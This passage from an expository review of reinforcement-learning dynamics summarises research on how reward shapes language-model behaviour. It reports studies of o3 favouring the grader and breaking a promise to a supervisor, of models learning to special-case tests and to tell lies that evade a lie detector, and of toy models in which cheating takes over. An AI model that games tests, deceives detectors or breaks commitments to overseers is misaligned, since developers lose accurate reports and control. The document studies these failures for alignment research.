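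$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which lowered J to 0.2. The model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a mathematics test, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were correct. The formula was less accurate for Llama-3.1-8B, which collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning.

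Errors that a model can learn to trigger do not average out. The survey describes a controlled study by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker for simple arithmetic tasks also accepted wrong answers if they contained a certain text. When that text was "python", the model answered 0.6% of questions correctly after training, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. When it was the opening word "Certainly", the share of correct answers levelled off at 64.3%. A text that the checker accepted only half the time did not cause this damage, because its advantage was too low.

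The loss of accuracy tracked the text's advantage multiplied by how often the model wrote it at the start. The expected update has the same form, since it weights each action's advantage by its probability. In these experiments, writing the text did cause the reward, so the credit went to the right action, even though the result was unwelcome.

The hardest case for the formula is a reward decided by a coin toss. J is then 0, and the expected update is zero because every action has the same expected reward. Yet in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues found that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, not far below the 29.1 points from correct rewards. The model already often wrote code as part of its reasoning, though it could not run it. The share of answers with such code rose from 65% to over 90%. Models from the Llama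 and OLMo families did not gain in the same way.

Shao and colleagues traced the effect to clipping, a common safeguard for making several updates from one batch of answers. With clipping, the algorithm stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved more than a set percentage, typically 20%, from its value when the model wrote the answer. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping stops the downward pushes at 0.72 but never stops the upward ones. Random rewards push in both directions equally often, so on balance the tokens that were already likely become more likely.

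On this explanation, the coding habit grew without having caused any reward, which contradicts the cause claim even when it is applied to actions and over many updates. The random rewards only kept the updates going, and a bias in the algorithm determined the direction of those updates.

Later work disputes how much the models learned. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy (how evenly it spreads probability over possible tokens) rather than exploiting information in the rewards. It also discusses possible contamination of the Qwen2.5-Math models, whose developers acknowledge in their technical report that the MATH training and validation sets are very similar. If a model has already seen much of a test, becoming more confident could raise its score without any new skill.

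*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave the model OLMo-2 random rewards for its responses to strings of random tokens. After 500 steps, the results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Two versions of OLMo-2 also changed by different amounts when they trained on identical answers with identical random rewards. The paper's explanation is that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour the model already has, and some random updates then reinforce it. This differs from the explanation based on clipping, but in both, the result depends on what the model was already inclined to do, and the reinforced behaviour need not have caused the reward.

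### Traits that accompany success

Most training uses informative rewards. Even then, traits that merely go along with success can spread, as the simulation by Soubki and colleagues showed. To track such changes, they use an equation that George Price developed in evolutionary biology. If T is the average level of a trait across a model's answers, one update changes it by

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega \, \Delta s]$$

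Here s is how much of the trait an answer shows, and ω is the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The first term, called selection, is positive if the update favours answers with more of the trait. The second, called transmission, covers changes in the trait level of the same answer, which can happen if s measures activity inside the network. The selection term is a covariance, so it can be positive whether or not the trait helped to earn the reward. The equation also can't forecast the model's probabilities after the update, because it needs them as inputs.

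Their experiment with hints resembles the shop example. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on arithmetic questions with four possible answers. Each prompt included another person's suggestion, which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. Only correct answers earned reward. After 100 updates, the models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a test. Hints had almost no influence on the models trained with less accurate hints or with none.

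Following a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing among four options. The habit of following the hint still took over when the hint was wrong on half of the questions, presumably because it earned more reward than this model's own arithmetic. So training discourages a habit only if the losses where it fails outweigh the gains elsewhere, as the expected update implies.

In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 features in the twelfth layer of Qwen3.5-2B-Base during 20 updates on arithmetic word problems. They chose five features that were initially associated with correct answers, five with wrong answers and five with neither. The correct-answer features generally became more active and the wrong-answer features less active, mostly within the first three to five steps, while the other five stayed near their starting levels. The selection term had a correlation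 of 0.98 with the measured changes.

This is only indirect evidence that credit goes to correlated features. The researchers froze the network up to the twelfth layer, so any given text produced exactly the same features before and after training. The features became more common because the model wrote more of the texts that contain them. The experiment could not test whether an update strengthens a bystander computation inside the network, because that effect would appear in the transmission term, which the freezing set to zero.

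### Which motive gets the credit

AI safety researchers worry most about cases where several motives would lead to the same rewarded action. A model might write correct code to be helpful or to get a high score, and a reward that depends only on the code cannot favour one motive over the other.

Geodesic examines this with a toy model in which the expected change in an option's logit is its probability times its advantage. Suppose a model uses one successful method on 20% of its attempts and another on 10%, and the rest fail. If success earns 1 and failure 0, the average reward is 0.3, so both methods have an advantage of 0.7. With a learning rate of 1, the first method's logit rises by 0.14 and the second's by 0.07. The ratio of their probabilities rises from 2 to about 2.15, and it keeps growing until the first method has nearly replaced the second.

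Chance had a similar effect in the simulations with sampled actions. Runs that began with two equally good and equally likely actions often ended with one or the other, depending on which the model happened to sample early.

Geodesic then replaces the methods with patterns of thought. An aligned and a misaligned pattern succeed equally often in training but lead to different actions elsewhere, and a third pattern usually fails. The update depends only on the action, so a success reinforces both successful patterns, including the one that wasn't active at the time. Each one's share of the credit depends on how common it was beforehand. Runs with different starting mixtures looked identical throughout training but behaved differently in new situations.

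In a further simulation, cheating earned a reward of 1 and honest work earned an average of 0.8, because the model could solve only 80% of the tasks. Starting from an even mix of the two, the model learned to cheat. When cheating was rare at the start, the model learned honest work first, but enough further training still led it to cheat. The starting mix therefore has a lasting effect only between patterns that earn the same reward.

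Geodesic cautions that these dynamics depend on how the toy model turns logits into probabilities. In the standard equation for natural selection, for example, two equally successful types keep their original ratio, so an early lead would last but not grow.

*Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which reasoning about reward can succeed more often than other reasoning. Each answer either involves such reasoning or does not, and each approach's success rate improves with use. In a single environment, reasoning about reward takes over if it starts out more successful and the alternative improves slowly, or if it improves fast enough to catch up. Practice in one environment also carries over to similar ones. If reasoning about reward starts out more successful and its skill carries over at least as well as task-specific skills, then adding environments favours it. The rarer it is at the start,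 the more environments it needs to take over.

The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at one way of doing a task does not help with the other. A commenter objected that reasoning about reward might depend on ordinary skill at each task. In that case it would bring little benefit of its own, and nothing in training would favor it. Another objection was that arithmetic probably carries over well between environments too, so carrying over well is not enough to distinguish seeking reward from useful general skills.

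Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) generalises such arguments with Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward. The paper reports that the framework was verified on a range of training setups and models. Separating the pressures matters here because two traits can spread equally fast for different reasons, and only one of them may have helped to earn the reward.

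The main evidence from real training is the o3 study, in which later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, define reward-seeking by its causal effect, as how much a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They trained two copies of each model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, with the preferences of the grader and the other party swapped between the copies. The preferences concerned coding style, and the measure is

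$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers not-}f)$$

where rate_f is how often the copy's code has the style f. The opposing preference is there because a model that only learns what the grader likes might conclude that users like it too. To check the method, they applied it to three models that they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it picked out the right one each time.

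The trend was specific to the grader, as gaps between the other parties changed much less over the run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper, also includes a test in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then can't finish its task without the tool. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version broke the promise at a rate close to 87% before it read any documents, so it may already have been acting as if the grader rewarded finishing the task.

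Both versions wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of their answers in tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. If that holds more generally, explicit thoughts about the grader did not become much more common over the run, but beliefs about the grader came to have more effect on what the model did. Under the cause claim, this happened because such beliefs had helped the model earn reward. But an update also strengthens the links from bystanders, so the beliefs could have gained influence just by being active during successful answers. The measurements show only what caused the behaviour after training, so they can't distinguish between these two explanations.

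It is also unclear how general the result is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. The models and their training differ in too many ways to tell why. Either outcome is consistent with the expected update, since beliefs about a grader gain influence only if they are active during training and tend to be active where following the grader earns more reward than the alternatives.

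## How does an update change behaviour in situations and answers that were not part of it?

In the earlier toy network with three units, a meal in the kitchen made the agent more likely to eat in the garden. This contradicts the scope claim, that an update changes behaviour only where the rewarded computation is active. But such a small network doesn't show how large these effects are in practice, or whether anyone can predict where they will appear.

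### The first-order rule

The scope claim is true of a lookup table. Some simple reinforcement learning programs store a separate row of numbers for each situation, with one number per action, and an update changes only the row for the situation the agent visited. After a rewarded meal in the kitchen, such an agent would behave exactly as before in the garden. It would also have to learn about every new room from scratch, so tables fail in environments with more situations than an agent can visit. A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, which lets it act sensibly in new ones but also means that an update in one situation affects its behaviour in others.

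To calculate the size of this effect, let ℓ(s) be the logit of eating in situation s. For an agent that either eats or does not, the policy-gradient update is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta \, A \, (y - p) \, \nabla_\theta \ell(s)$$

where y − p is the error at the logit, as before. In another situation s′, each weight shifts the logit by the weight's change multiplied by the logit's sensitivity to that weight. Adding this up over all the weights gives

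$$\Delta \ell(s') \approx \eta \, A \, (y - p) \, K(s', s), \qquad K(s', s) = \nabla_\theta \ell(s') \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(s)$$

An update made in one situation changes the agent's output in another by approximately the product of the step size, the advantage, the error in the situation where the agent acted, and the gradient overlap K, which is the inner product of the gradients for the two situations. The approximation is good for small steps because the terms it omits shrink with the square of the step size.

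In the kitchen and garden example, the gradient of the logit is the list of the units' signals, which is (1, 0, 1) in the kitchen and (0, 1, 1) in the garden. The kitchen's overlap with itself is 2 and its overlap with the garden is 1, so the garden's logit changes half as much as the kitchen's. With an error of 0.269, the logit rises by 0.538 in the kitchen and 0.269 in the garden, as calculated earlier. A corner of the garden with no food in view has an overlap of 0 with the kitchen, so its logit does not change. If the agent also had a bias, which is always on, every overlap would rise by 1. The garden's logit would then change two thirds as much as the kitchen's, and the logit in the corner without food would also change.

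Weights in lower layers add to the overlap. For a network with one hidden layer that reads the inputs x and x′ in the two situations,

$$K(s', s) = \sum_j h_j(s')\, h_j(s) + (x' \cdot x) \sum_j w_j^2 \, f'(z_j')\, f'(z_j)$$

where h_j is the output of hidden unit j, w_j is its outgoing weight, and f′ is the slope of its response in each situation. The first sum comes from the outgoing weights and the second from the weights into the hidden units. A hidden unit contributes to the second sum only if it can respond in both situations and already has some influence on the logit.

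The neural tangent kernel gives the overlap for every pair of inputs. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe it as a model-specific measure of similarity. They illustrate it with a small network that learns to recognise handwritten digits. An update on a picture of a 4 raises the probability of the label "4" for other 4s, but also for many 9s, because the two digits look alike. In the trained network, the average prediction for a 4 gives noticeable probability to 9, and the same happens with 5 and 3.

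This form of the rule assumes plain gradient descent, and Adam's rescaling can change the result greatly. In the earlier case, the food unit's signal is only 0.001 in the kitchen. Suppose it is 1 in the garden. After an update in the kitchen, plain gradient descent would change the logit in the garden by about a thousandth as much as in the kitchen, while Adam's first step would change it by almost as much. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) extends the theory to Adam, which requires a different kernel.

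### How much language models share

Superposition makes some overlap unavoidable, and the overlap can be negative. In the earlier example of three features that share two neurons, situations that contain different features have an overlap of −0.5. Adding a bias would raise this to 0.5 and each situation's overlap with itself from 1 to 2, so a quarter of the change would carry over in the same direction. Whether an update helps or harms performance elsewhere can therefore depend on details of the network unrelated to the task, such as whether it has a bias.

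In language models, the output weights usually contribute positively to the overlap. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) compared the activity just below the output layer for pairs of different texts, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The average was 0.61 for Pythia-2.8B, with a minimum of 0.25, and 0.66 for Qwen2.5-3B, with a minimum of 0.04. So when training rewards a token in one text, the change to the output weights makes that token somewhat more likely in other texts. Tomihari proves that if no pair has a negative inner product, this part of the update favours the rewarded token over all others in any context.

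A model does not end up writing the same word everywhere, partly because batches also contain answers with negative advantages, which should cancel much of the common push. The weights below the output layer also distinguish better between contexts. But models sample tokens to which they already assign high probability, so on Tomihari's account the common push reinforces existing preferences. This would explain why reinforcement learning tends to make language models more confident and their answers less varied.

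### Policy churn

The best-known measurement of how far single updates spread comes from agents that play Atari video games. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) studied two such agents, DoubleDQN and R2D2, on 15 games. Each agent uses a network to estimate the future reward from each action, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It also keeps an older copy of the network for training. The researchers compared the current network with the copy when the copy was exactly one update behind, using situations from the agent's stored experience.

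A single update changed the preferred action in about 9% of situations for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. Each DoubleDQN update used only 32 moments of play from a store of up to a million, so hardly any of the affected situations were part of the update. More than 50 practitioners, including three inventors of the original DQN agent, had guessed how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of situations, and their median guess was 1,000. At DoubleDQN's rate, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its preferred action about a million times in the average situation.

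Schaul and colleagues ruled out several explanations:

- Momentum was not necessary, since DoubleDQN's optimizer had none.
- Most of the switches were not between buttons that do the same thing. Giving the agents more redundant buttons hardly affected the rate.
- Churn stayed high when the researchers fixed the data partway through training, so that the agent's changing behaviour could no longer alter it.
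- It also stayed high when they replaced the agent's moving estimates with actual returns as the targets for learning.

Churn fell sharply when the researchers froze so much of the network that only a linear function was left to train. In the toy game Catch, a table-based method changed its policy far less than deep networks did, moving only 9% of the policy's probability over the whole of training, averaged across situations. The researchers conclude that churn probably needs both noisy updates and a network in which each update can affect every situation. A digit classifier also shares its weights across inputs, but they found no large churn in it, which suggests that noise matters too.

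A rate of 10% per update is less dramatic than it sounds, because the measure counts every change of first place, including those caused by a tiny shift between two actions with almost equal estimates. A training method that widens the gaps between estimates reduced churn substantially. In Pong, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of situations per update late in training, when performance had levelled off, so many of the switches must have made little difference to the score. Some switches were useful because they led the agents to try new things. Agents without deliberately random moves still learned well in many games, but performance collapsed in most games when the researchers also had the agent act on the older, rarely updated copy.

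These agents do not make policy-gradient updates, and Turner's essay covers only methods that do. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, found clear churn in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. Schaul and colleagues had thought churn might be much lower in such methods, because action probabilities change more smoothly than the top-ranked action does. PPO limits its updates by clipping, but the clipping applies only to situations in the current batch, so the policy can move past the limit in other situations.

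Tang and Berseth derive churn from the same product of overlap and error, then follow it over successive updates. Many agents train one network to estimate values and another to choose actions. Updating the value network also shifts its estimates for situations outside the batch, and the action network then learns from the shifted estimates. This changes the agent's actions, which alters what the value network has to estimate. Churn in each network can therefore amplify churn in the other, which Tang and Berseth call a chain effect.

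Their remedy, CHAIN, draws a second random batch at each step and penalises changes in the network's output on that batch. This raised scores on most of the simulated control tasks they tried, and the gain was large for big networks. CHAIN raised the average score of a PPO network four times wider than usual from 3,014 to 4,917 on Ant, a task with a four-legged robot. Some of the spread must therefore have been harmful. But the penalty suppresses both harmful spread and useful generalisation, so the scores don't show how much of each there was.

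Later work tries to measure churn as well as prevent it. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) uses the difference between successive policies to estimate how unsettled training still is.

Researchers who train language models call a similar problem interference between tasks. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on some problems lowered the likelihood of correct solutions to others. Average accuracy rose, but the number of problems that models could solve within 256 attempts fell. In *POPE* (2026), progress on a hard problem stalled when training also included an unrelated easy one, which the paper attributes to the same mechanism that lets learning transfer between related tasks. In *ReSI-Math* (2026), further training of Qwen3-VL-8B on one problem raised its success rate on it from 11 out of 16 attempts to 16, but its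 success on a family of problems it had already mastered fell from 64 out of 64 to 23. These results come from many updates, so they don't measure gradient overlap directly, but they are what one would expect if some overlaps were negative.

### Answers that the model did not give

An update also changes the probabilities of other answers to the same question. This happens even in a lookup table, because the probabilities in each row must add up to one. When a reward makes one answer more likely, the total probability of the others must fall. When a punishment makes an answer less likely, that total must rise, though some of the other answers can still become less likely.

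Suppose a model chooses among four answers, and an update with an advantage of −1 and a learning rate of 1 punishes one of them. The punished answer's logit falls by one minus its probability, and each other answer's logit rises by that other answer's probability.

| Answer | Probability before | After punishing D | After punishing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
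| C | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

When training punishes A, the other three answers all gain probability. When it punishes D, which was already unlikely, B and C lose much more probability than D does, and all the lost probability goes to A. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove for simple models that the most likely of the other answers always gains probability. The effect is stronger when the punished answer is less likely and when the model is more certain.

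A model that trains on its own answers rarely samples D, so it seldom gets this kind of update. The effect is more common in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Often neither answer comes from the model, so both may be unlikely. Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on small models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families and found that both answers became less likely, while the log-likelihood of the tokens that the model considered most likely rose from −113 to −63. The effect was weaker when they first trained the model on both answers, which made the rejected one less unlikely. After four rounds of DPO, the model with this extra training gave the better answer in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT.

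Similar answers also share weights, so their probabilities tend to rise and fall together. When Ren and Sutherland trained models to imitate example answers, rephrasings of those answers that were not in the training data also became more likely at first. An answer to one training question also became more likely as a reply to a different question. They suggest that this explains why fine-tuned models sometimes answer a question with facts that belong to another question.

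Because similar answers share much of a model's computation, training it to prefer one over the other can make the preferred answer less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They used DPO to train OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" as a reply to a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely.

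An update that favours "No" over "Never" can raise the logit of "Yes" more than either, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the network's last internal signal is a single number, and each word's logit is that number times the word's output weight, which is 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", the update moves the signal in the direction of −1 − (−2) = 1. If the signal rises by 1, the logit of "Yes" rises by 1, "No" falls by 1 and "Never" falls by 2. The gap widens, but "Yes" gains the most because subtracting the weight of "Never" from that of "No" cancels what they have in common and leaves a positive number, the same sign as the weight of "Yes".

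The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct generate pairs of replies to unsafe requests and trained it to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the requests, both replies were refusals, so the training mostly favoured one refusal over another. The model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The training had no goal other than refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

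DPO does not use rewards, but similar effects occur in the policy-gradient methods that developers use for reasoning models. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, tested GRPO, which compares each answer with the model's other attempts at the same question. They had small models answer each mathematics question eight times and kept the questions that received both right and wrong answers. For each question, they made a single update from the original weights and measured how the likelihood of the right answers changed.

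For some questions, the right answers barely became more likely, and for a significant share of questions in one model they became less likely, even though they had been rewarded. This was largely because wrong answers were punished. When Deng and colleagues removed the negative advantages that punish wrong answers, the likelihood of right answers usually rose much more. The smallest gains came on questions where the wrong answers were almost right, or were right but in the wrong format. Punishing such an answer also punishes the steps it shares with the right ones. However, removing all punishment lowered average test performance by 1.3%. Reducing punishment only for the tokens that most lowered the likelihood of right answers worked better.

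The damage can build up over many updates. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025), models learned to answer questions with a search engine. The likelihood of correct answers fell steadily while rewards were still rising, then dropped sharply before training collapsed. By that stage, a single update lowered the likelihood of correct answers for more than half of the questions tested. By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers began with a good search, so punishing the whole answer also punished the search. Less likely answers produce larger errors and so larger updates, which lowered the likelihoods further. A penalty on the tokens responsible for the decline prevented the collapse.

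In these experiments, reward did not strengthen even the behaviour that earned it. This does not contradict the policy-gradient formula, because each right answer's own contribution to the update raised that answer's probability, but other contributions lowered it by more.

### Can anyone say in advance what counts as similar?

Turner had allowed for some of this. In his footnote about the neural tangent kernel, he says that the kernel also determines which behaviours are easy to learn. His example is an agent that already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear. The update can build on what the agent has learned about wolves, so the agent may start to run from large furry animals in general. Since shard theorists have always spoken of similar inputs, a defender could object that the scope claim is stricter than the theory requires.

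The kitchen and garden example supports this reply. The overlap is 2 for each place with itself and 1 between the two places. If the errors in the two places are the same size, one update in each place changes each logit by 2 + 1 = 3 times its error when the errors have the same sign, and by 2 − 1 = 1 times its error when they have opposite signs. The agent therefore learns to eat in both places three times as fast as it learns to eat in one and not in the other. (3 and 1 are the eigenvalues of the table of overlaps, and Turner's footnote refers to the full set of them for a real network.) A learner like this extends what it has learned to similar situations first.

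If "similar" means only that the gradients overlap, the revised claim is true by definition, because it restates the first-order rule. It is a prediction only if someone can identify the similar situations before seeing the result of the update.

Human judgement of which answers are alike is an unreliable guide to which ones an update will affect. It works for 4s and 9s, and people would also recognise that two refusals are alike. But when Ren and Sutherland measured which answers a model treated as similar, all the answers written by ChatGPT were very similar to one another, whatever they meant. They suggest that the model was responding to phrases that ChatGPT often uses. An update on a polite refusal might then affect a harmful answer in the same style more than it would affect a blunt refusal.

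Measurements of the network itself do better. Razin and colleagues derived a score for how strongly a pair of answers should cause likelihood displacement:

$$\text{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

H⁺ is the sum of the network's final hidden states over all the tokens of the preferred answer, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected answer. Calculating the score requires running the model over the data once, with no training. The researchers ranked the pairs in a large dataset by this score, then trained a separate model on each of five groups of 512 pairs taken from different points in the ranking. Groups with higher scores always had worse displacement. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor a simpler comparison of hidden states predicted displacement. When the researchers trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores,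 training no longer reduced refusals.

Such a measurement stays valid only while the overlaps change little during training. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* that the kernel changes a great deal early in training and then keeps changing within a narrow range. Fine-tuning starts from a trained model, so its overlaps should be more stable. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that when language models were fine-tuned, the kernel changed in size but kept almost the same direction, with a similarity to the original above 0.99. Overlaps measured before fine-tuning could therefore predict which data would be useful throughout. But *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a fixed kernel does not necessarily describe fine-tuning, although a penalty for moving away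 from the original model can keep the description accurate.

So similarity can be specified in advance, at least for moderate amounts of fine-tuning, but only by measuring it in the particular network. A developer with a list of test prompts can do this. It helps much less with forecasts based on shard theory, which often concern situations that nobody can yet present to the network. The forecaster then has to guess which situations the network will treat as similar, and the experiments with refusals show that such guesses can be badly wrong.

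## Does it matter for later behaviour why the rewarded action was taken?

If reward strengthens the computations behind an action, two models rewarded equally for the same answer should develop differently when different computations produced it. Suppose one language model writes a correct program by solving the problem, and another writes the same program by working out what will pass the tests. Shard theory predicts that the first will become more inclined to solve problems and the second to aim for passing tests. Researchers have found differences of this kind, but the best-known experiment concerns the reasons a model writes down, which may not match the computations that produced its actions. Other experiments have found that training can strengthen a trait less when researchers make the trait more active during training.

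### Honest answers that led to cheating

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Alex Turner gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that came with test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the wrong one, which the researchers counted as a hack. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They generated answers with a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) telling the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases. With this prompt, 28% of its answers were hacks.
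2. They sampled ten answers per problem and kept only honest ones, using another language model as the judge. Azarbal also read many of the answers and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 answers.
3. They fine-tuned the model on these answers without the system prompt, as if each had been a reply to an ordinary request.

The model then hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. A second model, trained on honest answers with the system prompt left in place, hacked less often than before. Training on honest answers without the prompt led to nearly as much hacking as training on only hacks with the prompt.

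The researchers attribute this to the reasoning the model wrote before its code. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% pointed out that a test case was wrong. In one text, the model considered adding a condition to work around the incorrect tests, then wrote the correct logic anyway. Most texts were less suggestive. When a reader asked for random examples, Azarbal classed two of ten as suspicious, one as borderline and seven as innocent.

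GPT-4o also hacked more after training on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers without the prompt. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with, hacked less. But every model hacked more after training without the prompt than after training with it. These results help to rule out subliminal learning, in which a language model passes on traits through text that seems unrelated to them, as an alternative explanation, because it mostly works between copies of the same model. Subliminal learning may still have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

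The experiment used supervised training on filtered samples, not reinforcement learning, and covered only one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. The researchers think the mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. They also did not train a model on the code alone, which would have shown whether the written reasoning was responsible. Several commenters suggested this test, and Azarbal agreed it would be valuable.

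### What the backward pass sees

Turner called the result "a win for the frame of 'reward reinforces previous computations.'" That frame had led him to suggest that perfect labels might still produce bad behaviour, although he had not predicted the result precisely. He thinks the result shows that a trained policy depends on both the outputs and the intermediate computations that get rewarded. Oliver Daniels, a commenter, replied that researchers were already discussing models that earn reward for the wrong reasons well before 2022.

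Another commenter made a more serious objection by separating two claims about how a model generalises: that it depends on what the model writes while reasoning, and that it depends on why the model produces its text, including the reasoning. The experiment tests the first, while Turner's older essays concern the second. The commenter thought both were largely true but was more confident about the first, because a gradient favours whatever change most easily makes the same text more likely, and that change could involve a different computation from the one that wrote the text.

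The experiment separates these claims more sharply than the discussion suggests. Suppose a model writes an answer y after a prompt x, and training then pairs the answer with a different prompt x′. The update is proportional to

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x')$$

and x does not appear in it. Backpropagation uses the network's activity when the training software runs the answer through it after x′, so the response to the instruction to pass the tests is gone, except for its effect on the words. Training therefore strengthened whatever could produce those words without the instruction, not the computations that had actually produced them.

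When the researchers left the prompt in place, the network's activity in training was close to its activity when it wrote the answers. Hacking fell in this case, even though the claim that gradient updates reinforce only active computations should apply most directly to it.

The average update explains the difference. If training used all of the model's answers, without any filter, it would be

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x')\right] = -\nabla_\theta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\big)$$

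where KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, and the distribution for x stays fixed. The update makes the model behave after x′ more as it did after x. If the two prompts are the same, the average update is zero and the model can learn only from the filter, which removes hacks. If training drops the prompt, the model also learns to write without it what it used to write with it, including remarks about passing tests. The filter opposes this only in the final code. In GPT-4o-mini the learned reasoning evidently outweighed the honest code, while the GPT-4.1 models already hacked so often that the honest code had more to teach them.

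The experiment is therefore good evidence that rewarding an answer can make a model more likely to write the reasoning that came before it, even when that reasoning points towards something the reward excludes. We would expect this from the policy-gradient formula, which treats each written token as an action. The experiment is not evidence that training reinforces the hidden cause of a text.

### Recontextualization

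Reversing the contrast between the prompts should reverse the effect. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz et al., ICML 2026) describes a training method based on this idea. The model answers under a prompt that discourages some misbehaviour, and a flawed reward function scores the answers. The update then pairs those answers with a prompt that permits or requests the misbehaviour.

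In a post about the method, Azarbal and colleagues report an experiment on coding problems that included an incorrect test case, with the model rewarded for the number of tests it passed. Ordinary training of GPT-4.1-mini raised the share of hacks to about 33%. When the model was instructed to write general solutions while answering, but was then trained on those answers with an instruction to do anything to pass the tests, about 11% of its solutions were hacks and more than 53% were correct.

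They also trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward that favoured lies that got past a lie detector, which caught 70% of lies. Ordinary training raised the rate of deceptive replies by up to 48.6 percentage points, depending on the prompt and on how strongly a penalty kept the model near its starting point. With recontextualization, in which the model answered under a request for honesty but was trained on those answers without the request, the rate fell by 1.7 points. Recontextualization did slightly worse than ordinary training when the reward was already good. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training reduced deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, and recontextualization reduced it to 6.0%.

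When the answer is honest, the update teaches the model to stay honest even after a request to lie. In the coding task, changing the prompts improved behaviour even when the researchers did not select answers by reward, as the formula for the average update predicts. Separately, when a lie earns reward, the update reinforces it as compliance with a request, whatever led the model to tell it.

Part of the benefit in the deception experiment came from the mismatch between prompts, not from why the model took the rewarded action. The mismatch interacts with clipping and so limits how much the model learns. Even random instructions could therefore help, although the meaning of the prompt still made a difference.

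### Making a trait more active so that it grows less

Inoculation prompting applies the same idea to fixed training data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples that combined a useful skill with an unwanted trait, and added an instruction that asked for the trait. They tested the models without the instruction. They trained Qwen-2-7B on code solutions that were all hacks, each preceded by an instruction such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". The model then wrote more correct solutions and fewer hacks than one trained on the same code without such instructions. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than it had before training, probably because the hacked code still taught it proper syntax and how to follow instructions. Instructions unrelated to hacking worked much worse.

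Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later replied in English, often in capitals. When the prompt instead included an instruction to use capitals, the model later replied in Spanish without them.

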